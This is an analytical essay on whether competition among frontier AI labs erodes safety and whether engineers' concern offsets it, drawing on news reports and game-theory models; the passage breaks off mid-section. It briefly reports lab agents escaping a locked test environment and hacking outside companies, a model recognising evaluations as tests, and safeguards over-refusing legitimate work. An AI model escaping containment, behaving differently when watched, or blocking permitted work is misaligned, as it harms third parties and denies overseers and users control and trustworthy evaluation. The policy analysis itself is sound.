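# Competition between AI labs and whether engineers' concern for safety can offset it

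## The two claims and how to test them

The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems compete for customers, investors, staff and a technical lead. Critics argue that this competition will make the companies cut corners on safety. A common answer is that the companies' engineers take the danger seriously and work on safety nonstop.

Frontier labs are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Safety work is any work meant to lower the risk from these models.

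A version of the exchange took place on a conference panel in New Delhi on 14 October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *TASI 2026* (2026). Snigdha Bhardwaj, who heads trust and safety for generative AI at Google, described red-teaming, in which staff try to draw harmful output from their own model, and said "we do it constantly" until the model meets the company's bar. Pragya Misra of OpenAI said her company had slowed some training because safety came first. She added that it wanted to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that matches people at most mental work) as soon as possible, and before anyone else. Rohit Kumar of The Quantum Hub, a policy firm, replied that companies have a reason to protect their users' trust, but that they are competing in a fast-moving field and need regulation to fix the incentive. These positions are compatible, because engineers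 can test constantly while competition still raises the risk, so the dispute is about whether the testing is enough.

### Each claim at its strongest

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, stated the first claim in a January 2025 post reported by Fortune (2025): even if a lab truly wants to be responsible, "others can still cut corners to catch up", and this pushes everyone to speed up. This is best read as a claim that a lab with a given staff, view of the danger and skill at safety work will accept more risk with rivals close behind it than it would if they were absent or bound by the same limits. Nobody has to be careless or greedy for this to happen. Rodriguez (2026) explains in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that each week a company holds back, a rival can release a better model and win over customers, investors and researchers. When rivals each lower their standards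 because the others have done so, or may do so, the result is a race to the bottom.

That "may" matters because the labs see little of each other's work. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in late 2026 that he did not know whether Anthropic's development was safe and that Anthropic did not really know what OpenAI was doing either. He called this a "race dynamic in the fog of war", according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*. A rumour can be enough to redirect work. OpenAI set an internal model on a famous unsolved mathematics problem after seeing online talk that Anthropic had already solved it, according to Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*. A mathematics contest is not dangerous, but a similar rumour could lead a lab to bring forward a release. Altman's account deserves some scepticism,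 though, because blaming the race also excuses his own speed.

The second claim is weak in its everyday form because "nonstop" describes how long people work but not what they work on. In October 2025, top researchers and executives at the largest labs were regularly working 80 to 100 hours a week, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Workers Are Putting in 100-Hour Workweeks*. They cited rivalry and curiosity about what the next model could do, and many of those working the longest hours were improving core models or turning new capabilities into products. Long hours at a lab can therefore result from competition between labs.

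Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, makes a much better case in an interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, recorded in July 2025. Karnofsky argues that labs could take many cheap measures that would lower the risk a good deal without making them lose the race. Engineers have to work out what those measures are. Once one lab has shown that a measure is cheap, others may adopt it. He also says that a lab can compete at the frontier while putting safety first, and that Anthropic was doing both, but that "this may not last". If rivals raise their standards to win staff, customers or public trust, the process is a race to the top, which Anthropic has named as its aim since its early years.

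Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president and says he is not a neutral party, nonetheless concedes that he sees no way to a low level of risk without government policy. He presents measures that demand little of labs as a way to make a bad situation better. A year later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that investment in risk prevention was no longer enough by itself and that the labs also needed pacing, which means slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without a full halt. So two of the people best placed to defend the second claim do not say that safety work alone cancels the effect of competition.

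Critics often call the race a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each party does better by taking the risky option whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither took it. Karnofsky rejects this description because he thinks too many of the players have no wish to slow down and would be delighted if Anthropic did. If he is right, a careful lab still faces the pressure described in the first claim, since it has to keep pace with rivals. But the remedy changes, because one lab's restraint would achieve little and an agreement among willing labs would leave out the labs that most need it.

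### Who the labs are and how they earn money

Concern about safety helped to create the competition, because people worried about AI kept founding new labs. In *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*, Mallaby, who wrote a book about DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis, told Mounk that DeepMind's two scientific founders met at a safety lecture. Elon Musk and Altman discussed OpenAI in 2015 as a more responsible alternative to DeepMind, and a group that thought OpenAI was unsafe later left to start Anthropic. Musk, who had spoken of his terror of AI since 2012, later founded xAI.

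The labs sell subscriptions to chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and they charge businesses to use their models. Google and Meta can fund AI from advertising, but substantially all of Anthropic's revenue comes from AI, according to the prospectus for its stock-market listing of late 2026. That revenue grew from $4.59 billion in all of 2025 (Mint, *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*, 2026) to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone (Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). Anthropic still made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter and blamed it mainly on expensive short-term computing. It has also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, so it needs its sales to keep growing.

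Sales in turn depend on new models. More than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, and neither Anthropic, OpenAI nor Google has led the market for long. In June 2026 Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* put Anthropic in front but warned that its lead could be brief. By the autumn *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, described a quarter in which Anthropic had struggled against OpenAI. The Yeni Şafak article also cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open models, which anyone can download and run, trail the paid ones by only about four months. If that is right, a lab that held a finished model back for four months would then have to compete with free models of about equal ability.

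The rivals also have business ties to one another. Google and Amazon are Anthropic's competitors, shareholders, suppliers and resellers. Anthropic has agreed to pay the SpaceX group up to $120.5 billion for computing, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026).

### From pretraining to release

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of data. Safety work at this stage is mostly filtering dangerous material out of the data and security, which means preventing theft of the model and, increasingly, keeping it inside its test environment. Pausing at this stage is expensive because the lab has usually committed to paying for the chips whether or not it uses them.

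In the training that follows, developers reward the outputs they want and discourage the rest. Much alignment work, which aims to make a model pursue what its developers and users intend, happens at this stage. This work takes researchers' time and computing power that the lab could otherwise use to make the model more capable.

Staff and outside evaluators then test whether the model can help with tasks such as a cyberattack or making a biological weapon, and they look for signs that it deceives its users or escapes control. The lab's safety framework, a published policy, sets out which capabilities the lab treats as dangerous and which safeguards they require. The lab reports the results in a system card, a document that describes the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. Careful testing takes weeks, and fixing the problem behind a bad result can take many more.

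Labs also use models internally, often before any customer sees them, and this internal deployment is now a large part of how they operate. Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). A lab that restricts a doubtful model internally therefore slows its own research, including any progress towards recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors. But internal use can also cause harm, so delaying a public release while staff keep using the model deals with only part of the danger. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, one of them the AI platform Hugging Face, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. By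 December, employees of OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly worried that unreleased models were becoming too powerful to launch safely, according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

At release the lab adds safeguards against misuse, such as automated classifiers that scan requests and block some, and it monitors what users and models do. These measures can directly reduce revenue. In September 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, OpenAI warned that safeguards on its new model Astra might mistake legitimate work for misuse and slow or stop it. In the same week Anthropic, whose customers had complained of refusals, released updated models with 85 per cent fewer interventions on medical and biological questions. Interventions could have fallen because a better classifier made fewer false alarms without reducing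 safety, or because a looser one let more real misuse through.

Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, argues that practical controls like these matter more than anyone's attitude. According to Hindustan Times' *Amazon AWS CEO Matt Garman says better engineering, not a ‘kill switch’*, he wrote that companies earn trust by engineering systems whose outcomes stay controlled whatever runs inside them. For example, an AI agent should have no more permissions than the person who operates it, and developers should stress-test the controls. His argument supports the second claim, since engineers build these controls, but it shifts the focus from how worried engineers are to which controls they have installed.

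### Three meanings of "offset"

Whether engineers' concern offsets competition depends on what "offset" means. In the weakest sense, concern leads to more safety work. In a stronger sense, it changes a decision, so that the lab delays a model, refuses a contract or adopts a stricter rule. In the full sense, the final risk is no higher than it would be without competition.

Suppose a lab has fifty people working on safety and doubles that number after a frightening incident. The larger team runs twice as many tests and finds a fault that would take four more weeks to fix. A rival plans to release in two weeks, so the executives keep their release date and describe the fault in the system card. The extra safety work has not changed the release date. Without a close rival, the executives would have taken the four weeks, so competition has increased the risk.

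Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a serious accident was 10 in 1,000 with the small team, is 7 in 1,000 with the large one, and would have been 4 in 1,000 if the large team had also had the extra four weeks. The engineers lowered the risk by 3 in 1,000, which is a worthwhile reduction, but competition prevented a further reduction of the same size. It is therefore right both to credit this lab's engineers with making it safer and to blame competition for the risk that remained because the team lacked those four weeks.

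Real cases are less clear. Rodriguez describes how OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and test Astra further. Astra recognised about half of the tests as tests, which makes good behaviour in them hard to interpret, and the testers told OpenAI that they could not tell whether the model was safe. OpenAI did more safety work and changed its decision on training, but it still released Astra, at first limiting the model's strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers. The case does not show what OpenAI would have done without rivals.

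A lab can also change its decision without changing the world's risk much. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the department cut its use of Claude. Hours later OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns, so it may not have agreed to everything Anthropic refused, but the department still found another supplier.

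### Who decides inside a lab

"The lab" is shorthand for people with different jobs and powers. Engineers build models and products. Safety researchers test and align the models, and can report that one is not ready. Managers divide staff and computing power between engineering and safety work. Executives decide whether to train, release or wait, and investors supply the money everyone else depends on.

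Concern for safety is uneven even among employees. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and had also worked at OpenAI, said that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood the risks and were "locked in a race to get there first", according to Fortune (2026). His account of Anthropic is the more troubling one for the second claim, because he says the staff's concern has itself become a reason to race, as they believe no rival would act as responsibly. Coxon is only one former employee, and others inside may see it differently. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that some AI workers were also urging top executives to pause, while their companies weighed planned share listings, the risk of antitrust trouble if they agreed to slow down together, and Chinese competitors.

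Executives can share engineers' concern for safety, and several signed an employee letter on slowing AI development in July 2026. They can also act on it quickly by reassigning staff. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work around August, after the Hugging Face attack. Those engineers did not need to be more worried than before, because someone with authority reassigned them.

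Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust that generally elects a majority of the board and whose members have no financial stake. A company owned by the founders holds 50.1 per cent of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. Employees hold a separate class of stock that carries votes only on "certain limited matters". According to thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees therefore have some formal power, but far less than the founders, and they have no general vote on whether to release a model.

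### What the evidence has to answer

Testing whether engineers' concern for safety fully offsets competition would mean comparing today's labs with the same labs in a world without rivals. Nobody can observe that world, so the evidence is indirect. Support for the first claim would include labs that lowered a standard and gave a rival's conduct as the reason, and experiments or models that show when competitive pressure should have an effect. Cases in which customers or recruits rewarded the more careful company would count against it.

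The second claim depends less on the amount of safety work than on how fast it grows relative to the capabilities it has to control. It also depends on whether worried employees can do anything short of resigning that changes a release, and whether any have. Labs describe their own practices favourably, so someone outside has to check. Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to a lab. The first claim can be tested by looking at what labs lost when they delayed a release, since small losses would weaken it and an loss of customers would strengthen it. If caution does put a lab at a disadvantage, the remaining question is whether common limits or laws could remove that disadvantage, so that engineers' concern no longer has to overcome the company's own interest.

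## Why competition can make careful labs take more risk

The argument that competition makes even careful labs take more risk has four premises: safety work takes time, being first brings an advantage, an unsafe winner would harm everyone, and no lab can make its rivals take the same care. If any of these is false, the argument weakens or fails.

### The four premises

Safety work can slow a lab down when a test or a repair delays a model, or when it takes chips and researchers away from making the model more capable. But some safety work also helps a lab compete. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a lab would do it with or without rivals. If all safety work were like that, competition would do little harm. The argument therefore applies only to safety work that a lab wouldn't do for commercial reasons alone. There would be less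 of this work if labs had the kind of safety measures Karnofsky hopes for, which take little time and few resources.

The rewards for being first include market share, the best staff and data, and a chance to set industry standards, according to Grey and Segerie's *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). Without these rewards, a lab could wait a month, release a safer model and earn just as much. A lab also has less to fear from a delay if it expects its customers to return as soon as it catches up than if it expects to lose them for good. Customers who pay extra for safety would further weaken the incentive to be first.

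The harm from an unsafe winner falls on everyone, which weakens each lab's incentive to be careful. A lab that causes a disaster bears only part of the harm, and a careful lab suffers even if another lab causes the disaster. A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has more reason to test its products. Drug companies also hurry to reach the market, but Grey and Segerie point out that they rarely compete by cutting safety, because regulators can reject a drug, injured patients can sue and doctors prefer medicines with a good record. Lawsuits would do less to deter an AI disaster that cost far more than the company was worth.

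The last premise is that no lab can make another wait, or reliably tell whether another is waiting. If labs could sign and enforce an agreement, each could take the extra weeks without falling behind, and the other three premises would matter much less. But Karnofsky's objection applies here too, since a lab that wanted to race regardless would refuse to sign.

### A two-lab illustration

A small game with hypothetical numbers shows how the premises combine. Two equally able labs each choose to be Careful or Fast. If they make the same choice, each wins half the time. Otherwise, the Fast lab wins 80 per cent of the time. The chance of disaster is 5 per cent if a Careful lab wins and 20 per cent if a Fast lab wins. The winner earns 100 if there is no disaster. If there is one, each lab loses L, whichever of them caused it.

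A Fast lab facing a Careful one wins 80 per cent of the time and avoids disaster in 80 per cent of those wins, so it expects to earn 64. The overall chance of disaster is 17 per cent, of which 16 percentage points come from the Fast lab's wins and 1 from the Careful lab's. The same steps give the other results.

| A lab's choice | Its rival's choice | The lab's expected payoff | Chance of disaster |
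|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 47.5 − 0.05L | 5% |
| Fast | Careful | 64 − 0.17L | 17% |
| Careful | Fast | 19 − 0.17L | 17% |
| Fast | Fast | 40 − 0.2L | 20% |

Both labs are better off if both are Careful than if both are Fast, whatever the value of L, but each lab controls only its own choice. Against a Careful rival, going Fast earns a lab an extra 16.5 and raises the chance of disaster by 12 percentage points, which is worth it as long as L is below 137.5. Against a Fast rival, going Fast earns an extra 21 and raises the chance of disaster by only 3 percentage points, because the rival would probably win against a Careful lab and the outcome is already dangerous. Going Fast is then worth it as long as L is below 700.

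When L is below 137.5, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If L is 100, two Careful labs get 42.5 each and two Fast labs get 20 each. Both still go Fast, because going Fast gets a lab 47 instead of 42.5 against a Careful rival, and 20 instead of 2 against a Fast one. When L is between 137.5 and 700, it is a coordination game, and each lab does best by matching its rival's choice. Above 700, a lab does better by being Careful whatever its rival does.

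Concern for safety inside a lab raises L, because executives who would be horrified by a disaster, or who know that their best engineers would be, count it as a larger loss than an investor might. If L rises from 50 to 130, the labs' choices don't change, because both values produce a prisoner's dilemma. If it rises from 100 to 300, two Careful labs no longer have a reason to speed up, since going Fast would cut a lab's payoff from 32.5 to 13. But two labs that are already Fast will stay Fast, because a lab that slowed down alone would see its payoff fall from −20 to −32.

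In this middle range, concern makes mutual caution stable but does not produce it, and each lab's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If L is 150, Careful is the better choice only if a lab is about 92 per cent sure that its rival will be Careful too. The threshold falls to 50 per cent when L is 250 and 12 per cent when L is 500. More concern therefore reduces how much a lab needs to trust its rival, but that trust still has to come from something other than concern.

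The middle range is so wide because the labs share the harm from a disaster. If the loss L fell only on the lab that caused the disaster, being Careful would be the better choice against any rival once L passed about 233, instead of 700, because a rival's accidents would no longer harm a Careful lab.

Concern for safety can even lead a lab to go Fast if it distrusts its rival. Suppose a lab thinks that disaster would follow 40 per cent of a Fast rival's wins but only 20 per cent of its own. It then puts the chance of disaster against a Fast rival at 33 per cent if it is Careful and 30 per cent if it is Fast. Going Fast looks more profitable and safer, so raising L strengthens the case for going Fast. Coxon described much the same reasoning among Anthropic's staff. If two labs each believe this about the other, both go Fast, though at most one of them can be right.

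Safety work can have a similar side effect. Suppose engineers halve the danger of a Fast win, from 20 to 10 per cent. If both labs were already Fast, the chance of disaster also halves. But if L is 300 and both labs were Careful, a lab can now expect 45 by switching to Fast, compared with 32.5 if it stays Careful. Both labs switch, and the chance of disaster rises from 5 to 10 per cent. The example is extreme, but it shows why better safeguards at a given speed do not guarantee a safer result if labs can respond by changing speed.

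### Close races and what rivals know

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams can choose any safety level from 0 to 1, rather than just two levels. Each team has a capability, which is how quickly it could build powerful AI if it took no precautions, and its safety level is subtracted from that speed. The fastest team after this subtraction wins, and its safety level is the probability that no disaster follows. Winning safely is worth 1, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival wins safely, a team gets 1 minus its "enmity", so a team with an enmity of 1 regards a rival's safe victory as no better than a disaster.

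*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) reuses the model to study a promise by AI firms to share very large profits. It says the model produces a race to the bottom because cutting safety improves a team's chance of winning. The cuts stop at a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice. If the teams can all see one another's capability, the leader's safety level at that point equals its lead over the runner-up divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the leader took more precautions, the runner-up would gain by cutting its own precautions and overtaking.

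For example, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3 when enmity is 1, which leaves a 70 per cent chance of disaster. If enmity is 0.5, it chooses a level of 0.6, and the chance falls to 40 per cent. The leader can be equally skilled and equally frightened of disaster in both cases, because the difference comes from how much the runner-up minds losing. Distrust between labs raises the risk here in much the same way as in the two-lab game, since a team that expects a rival to use AI badly has high enmity towards it.

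More teams make the race closer. If capabilities are spread evenly over some range, the average gap between the top two teams is a third of that range when two teams compete and a sixth when five do. The leader's safety level falls as the gap narrows. According to the abstract of *Racing to the precipice*, extra teams are especially dangerous when taking risks matters more than skill in deciding who wins.

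It also reports that, surprisingly, information raises the danger. Suppose there are two teams, capability ranges from 0 to 1, and enmity is 1. If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, because a further cut would lower the value of winning by more than it improved the odds. If both teams know both capabilities, they can see when the race is close enough for a small cut in safety to decide it. The leader's safety level then equals its lead, which averages one third, so the chance of disaster rises from 50 to about 67 per cent.

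As the EA Forum's *AI race* notes, the model would fit any technology in which the first team gets a disproportionate share of the benefits and teams can speed up by relaxing precautions. Its main weakness as a model of AI labs is that each team chooses only once, so no team can respond when a rival cuts corners or slow down on condition that the others do.

### When rivals can respond to each other

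In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can each choose any speed from 0 to 1 at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a constant speed, g, which is below 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays within what safety knowledge can handle. Once it goes beyond that, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk stays the same or grows as the leading firm gets further ahead of safety knowledge.

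Each firm's profit rises with its own progress, at a rate α, and falls with its rival's, at a smaller rate β. Fudenberg and Koh compare the danger of racing, expressed as a single constant rate, with two cut-offs:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint restraint is not.
- Between that value and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and permanent racing is not.

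The middle band has the same structure as the coordination game. Its width is (1 − g)β, so it exists only because one firm's progress hurts the other. In one of the paper's numerical examples, g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, so the band runs from 0.5 to 1, and the danger, at 0.9, falls inside it. Two firms that start level at the safety threshold do about 16 per cent better if they pace together than if they race. But a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing, then races again once the rival catches up, ends up about 1.5 per cent worse off than if it had never slowed. That small loss is enough to make a profit-seeking leader refuse to slow down.

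These firms care only about their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also counted the harm to society, which is how the concern of a lab's staff or executives would enter the model. Engineers could also help by making safety knowledge advance faster. That lowers both cut-offs, because a firm that stays within the threshold gives up less growth. This result is more hopeful than the one in the two-lab game because safety research here raises the speed at which a firm can develop safely, instead of making reckless development less dangerous.

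Racing can still be an equilibrium when the danger grows in proportion to the gap, even if safety knowledge advances almost as fast as the firms can. Pacing also depends on where the firms start. If capabilities are already far beyond the threshold, the leader prefers to keep racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would give up too much growth and leave the firms exposed to danger for too long.

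Secrecy makes restraint harder. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between when a firm develops a capability and when its rival can see it in a released model. During the delay, a firm can race while appearing to pace, and it keeps the resulting lead even if the rival races in response. When the danger is in the middle range and its maximum stays below the upper cut-off, firms can sustain pacing only if the delay is short enough. They suggest that an embedded evaluator, such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, could shorten the delay.

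This seems to contradict Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, for whom information was dangerous. A team that chooses only once will cut more safety work if it knows the race is close, but a team that can respond later can make its restraint conditional on the progress it sees its rival making. Labs release model after model, so the second case is closer to their situation. Even so, news of a rival's breakthrough can also make a lab rush, as the mathematics rumour did at OpenAI.

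### What the incentive to race consists of

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates the reasons a lab has to hurry. In the model, three labs develop AI from the point where it can automate machine-learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing to use to make models more capable. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three have at stake. If there is no catastrophe, a lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize.

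Gan calculates how much danger another month of delay must remove for a lab to accept it. He measures danger as accumulated hazard, a scale on which a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe is about 1.39. Labs bound by a common rule accept another month if it removes at least 0.0025, but a racing lab requires 0.083, or 33 times as much. The racing lab's threshold is Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly cost of waiting for income, κ is how much arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning the prize, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake.

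With Gan's numbers, the loss from waiting contributes 0.0025. Another 0.005 arises because each lab counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds. The remaining 0.075 comes from the contest for the prize, in which any lab's head start lowers the others' odds of winning. Some lab gets the prize in any case, so hurrying to win it creates nothing for the industry as a whole.

The race takes 18 months in this calculation and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common rule would stretch it to 69 months and cut the chance to 6 per cent. If the contest disappeared but each lab still ignored two thirds of the danger it caused, the chance would be 12 per cent, which closes 91 per cent of the gap between 75 and 6 per cent. Removing the contest has a smaller effect if labs first start to count all the danger they cause. That change lowers the chance to 33 per cent, and removing the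 contest afterwards closes only 39 per cent of the original gap. The average across the two orders is about 65 per cent. When Gan starts from a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe instead, the average is 44 per cent, and the danger that labs impose on one another explains the larger part of the gap.

These figures are not forecasts. Gan takes the 75 per cent assumption from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the strength of the contest so that racing labs spend half their computing on research. He acknowledges that this choice is partly why the contest plays a large role in the results. The model is more useful for comparing the effects of different changes.

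It suggests, for instance, that safety work helps but that racing labs offset some of the benefit by putting more computing into capabilities. If safety research became a quarter more productive, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 per cent if the labs kept the same speed, but only to 66 per cent with their response included. If every lab raised the share of its computing used for safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the chance would fall to about 54 per cent. The same share under a common rule would bring it to about 4 per cent. Gan expects the audits in the White House Accord to have the same limitation, because they let each lab choose its own speed.

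One lab slowing down alone reduces the risk even less. If a single lab slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut the share of their computing that goes to research from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent. This reduction is 27 per cent of what the rule would achieve if it bound every lab. The result is similar in the two-lab game, where one Careful lab facing a Fast one lowers the risk from 20 to 17 per cent, a fifth of the reduction with two Careful labs.

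Adding labs raises the danger in Gan's model too, from 53 per cent with two labs to 81 per cent with four or five. This happens because each lab takes into account a smaller share of the danger it creates and has more rivals to take the prize from, whereas in the older model the cause is a narrowing lead. If every new lab adds danger of its own, individual labs may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

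In this model, the race would disappear if labs published every advance immediately, because no lab could get ahead and each would bear all the danger its research added. Gan notes that this is an idealized form of open source. Real labs publish late and hold some findings back, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

### An experiment with human players

Equations show what profit-seeking players would do under given rules, but people may behave differently. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that finds participants for studies. Of these, 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 338 people from 172 pairs. South Africans made up 44 per cent of them and Poles 11 per cent.

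Each participant played a company racing against one other company. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Choosing Safe moved a company forward 1 step, and choosing Unsafe moved it 1.5. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 unit that round, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a one-in-five chance of being the last, which gives nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, and players who tied shared them.

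A player who chose Unsafe risked losing everything earned in the race, but only if they won or tied. The risk rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

These rules make a little unsafe play very attractive. In a nine-round race in the 90 per cent group, each player gets 59 units if both always choose Safe. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player finishes half a step ahead and wins about 110 units, with a 10 per cent chance of losing them, for an average of about 99. So it is not surprising that participants often chose Unsafe, even in the most dangerous group.

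Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions in advance, and the predictions failed. People in the 90 per cent group chose Unsafe about as often as people in the 60 per cent group, and a separate measure of each person's willingness to take risks did not predict their choices. People in the 10 per cent group, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe more often, by about a third of a standard deviation, a small to moderate difference. One caption in the paper gives the opposite direction, but the signs in the regression table and the paper's discussion support the direction reported here.

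The results most relevant to competition came from exploratory analysis after those predictions had failed, so they need confirmation. The strongest result concerns players who had chosen Safe in the previous round and were roughly level in the race. Their odds of choosing Unsafe next were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had chosen Unsafe in that previous round as if the rival had chosen Safe. A player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would then choose it about 65 per cent of the time.

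Participants who lagged also chose Unsafe more often, as the title says, but the evidence for this is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step behind went with 34 per cent higher odds of an Unsafe choice in one of the two fullest statistical models and 27 per cent higher odds in the other. Only the 34 per cent estimate was statistically significant, and only just (p = 0.048). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest that those in front were more likely to choose it again. Falling behind may push cautious players towards risk, but the title's "drives" is a strong word for a pattern that depends on the player's previous choice.

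The two researchers also built a simplified version of the game with four fixed strategies. At a maximum risk of 90 per cent, the only equilibrium strategy was to start with Safe and then copy the rival. At 10 and 60 per cent, the equilibrium strategies started with Unsafe. Similarly, in the two-lab game, a large enough loss makes caution the better choice. The human players were much less consistent than the fixed strategies. Many chose Unsafe in the first round and then reacted to their rival.

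### From players to companies

People in the same company can disagree about L, but the games give each lab only one value. In the two-lab game, a lab's engineers might put the loss from a disaster at 800 and its chief executive at 100. If the executive decides, the lab goes Fast, even though most of its staff would choose Careful. The games are therefore of little use for judging how far worried employees can change a lab's behaviour until someone specifies whose value of L the lab uses to choose.

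The size of the prize is also uncertain. The experiment gives 100 units to whoever is half a step ahead, and Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman assume a single winner. The AI market has not worked like that so far, since no lab has led it for long. In Gan's model, a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5 but does not guarantee that it wins. The outcome is very sensitive to this number. If he makes the contest half as decisive, the chance of catastrophe in the race falls from 75 to 49 per cent. If he makes it twice as decisive, the chance rises to 81 per cent. The strength of the whole argument therefore depends heavily on how quickly customers leave a lab that delays, and whether they come back.

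Penalties can also reduce the incentive to take risks. *To regulate or not* (2019), an earlier paper Han co-wrote, models teams that share the market in proportion to their speed. A team caught developing unsafely earns nothing that round. If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, an Unsafe team facing one Safe team takes 60 per cent of the market instead of half. A chance of being caught above one in six would wipe out that gain, leaving aside the cost of safety work and any final prize. Real labs risk lawsuits, lost contracts and investigations, which the participants in the experiment did not face.

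However, the experiment probably understates one pressure. A player who always chose Safe was in no danger, even with an Unsafe rival, but being careful doesn't protect a lab from a catastrophe its rival causes.

The results may also depend on who is playing. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) repeats the game with language models instead of people and extends it to more than two companies. The models followed more extreme policies than people, whose play varied more. If players differ this much under the same rules, the choices anonymous volunteers make within two minutes may not predict those of executives who deliberate for weeks with lawyers and safety researchers.

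Every participant in the experiment had a rival, and only the maximum risk differed between groups. The results can suggest how people behave within a race, but they cannot show that the race made anyone less careful, as Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge. Testing whether it did would require a group that developed the technology alone, with the same dangers and comparable rewards.

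## When competition rewards safety

In the games described so far, a lab that takes care gives up speed and gets nothing from the market in return. Real labs sell to businesses that dislike faults, hire researchers who can choose between employers, and depend on the trust of investors and governments. If these groups reward care strongly enough, rivalry could raise safety standards.

In the two-lab game, customers must offer a much larger reward to restore caution than to preserve it. Suppose that L, the loss from a disaster, is 100, and that customers pay a Careful winner extra. A premium of about 10 per cent is enough to stop a lab from speeding up when its rival is Careful. But a lab with a Fast rival needs a premium of about 95 per cent before it gains by slowing down, because it will probably lose and never collect the premium.

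### Faults that customers notice

A business that builds a product on a language model has its own reasons to want a safe one. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives the example of competing travel agencies that use a chatbot for customer service. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The agency can train the model further on its own data, or pay the model's provider to make it safer.

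Tsoy models this as a game with four steps. The provider first decides how much safety training to do, then each firm bargains with the provider over a fee, the firms add their own safety training, and finally they compete for sales. A firm's cost per unit is a + b/s^β, where s is the amount of useful safety data behind the firm's version of the model, b is what accidents cost when s is 1, β is how quickly extra data reduces that cost, and a is the cost that remains with perfect training.

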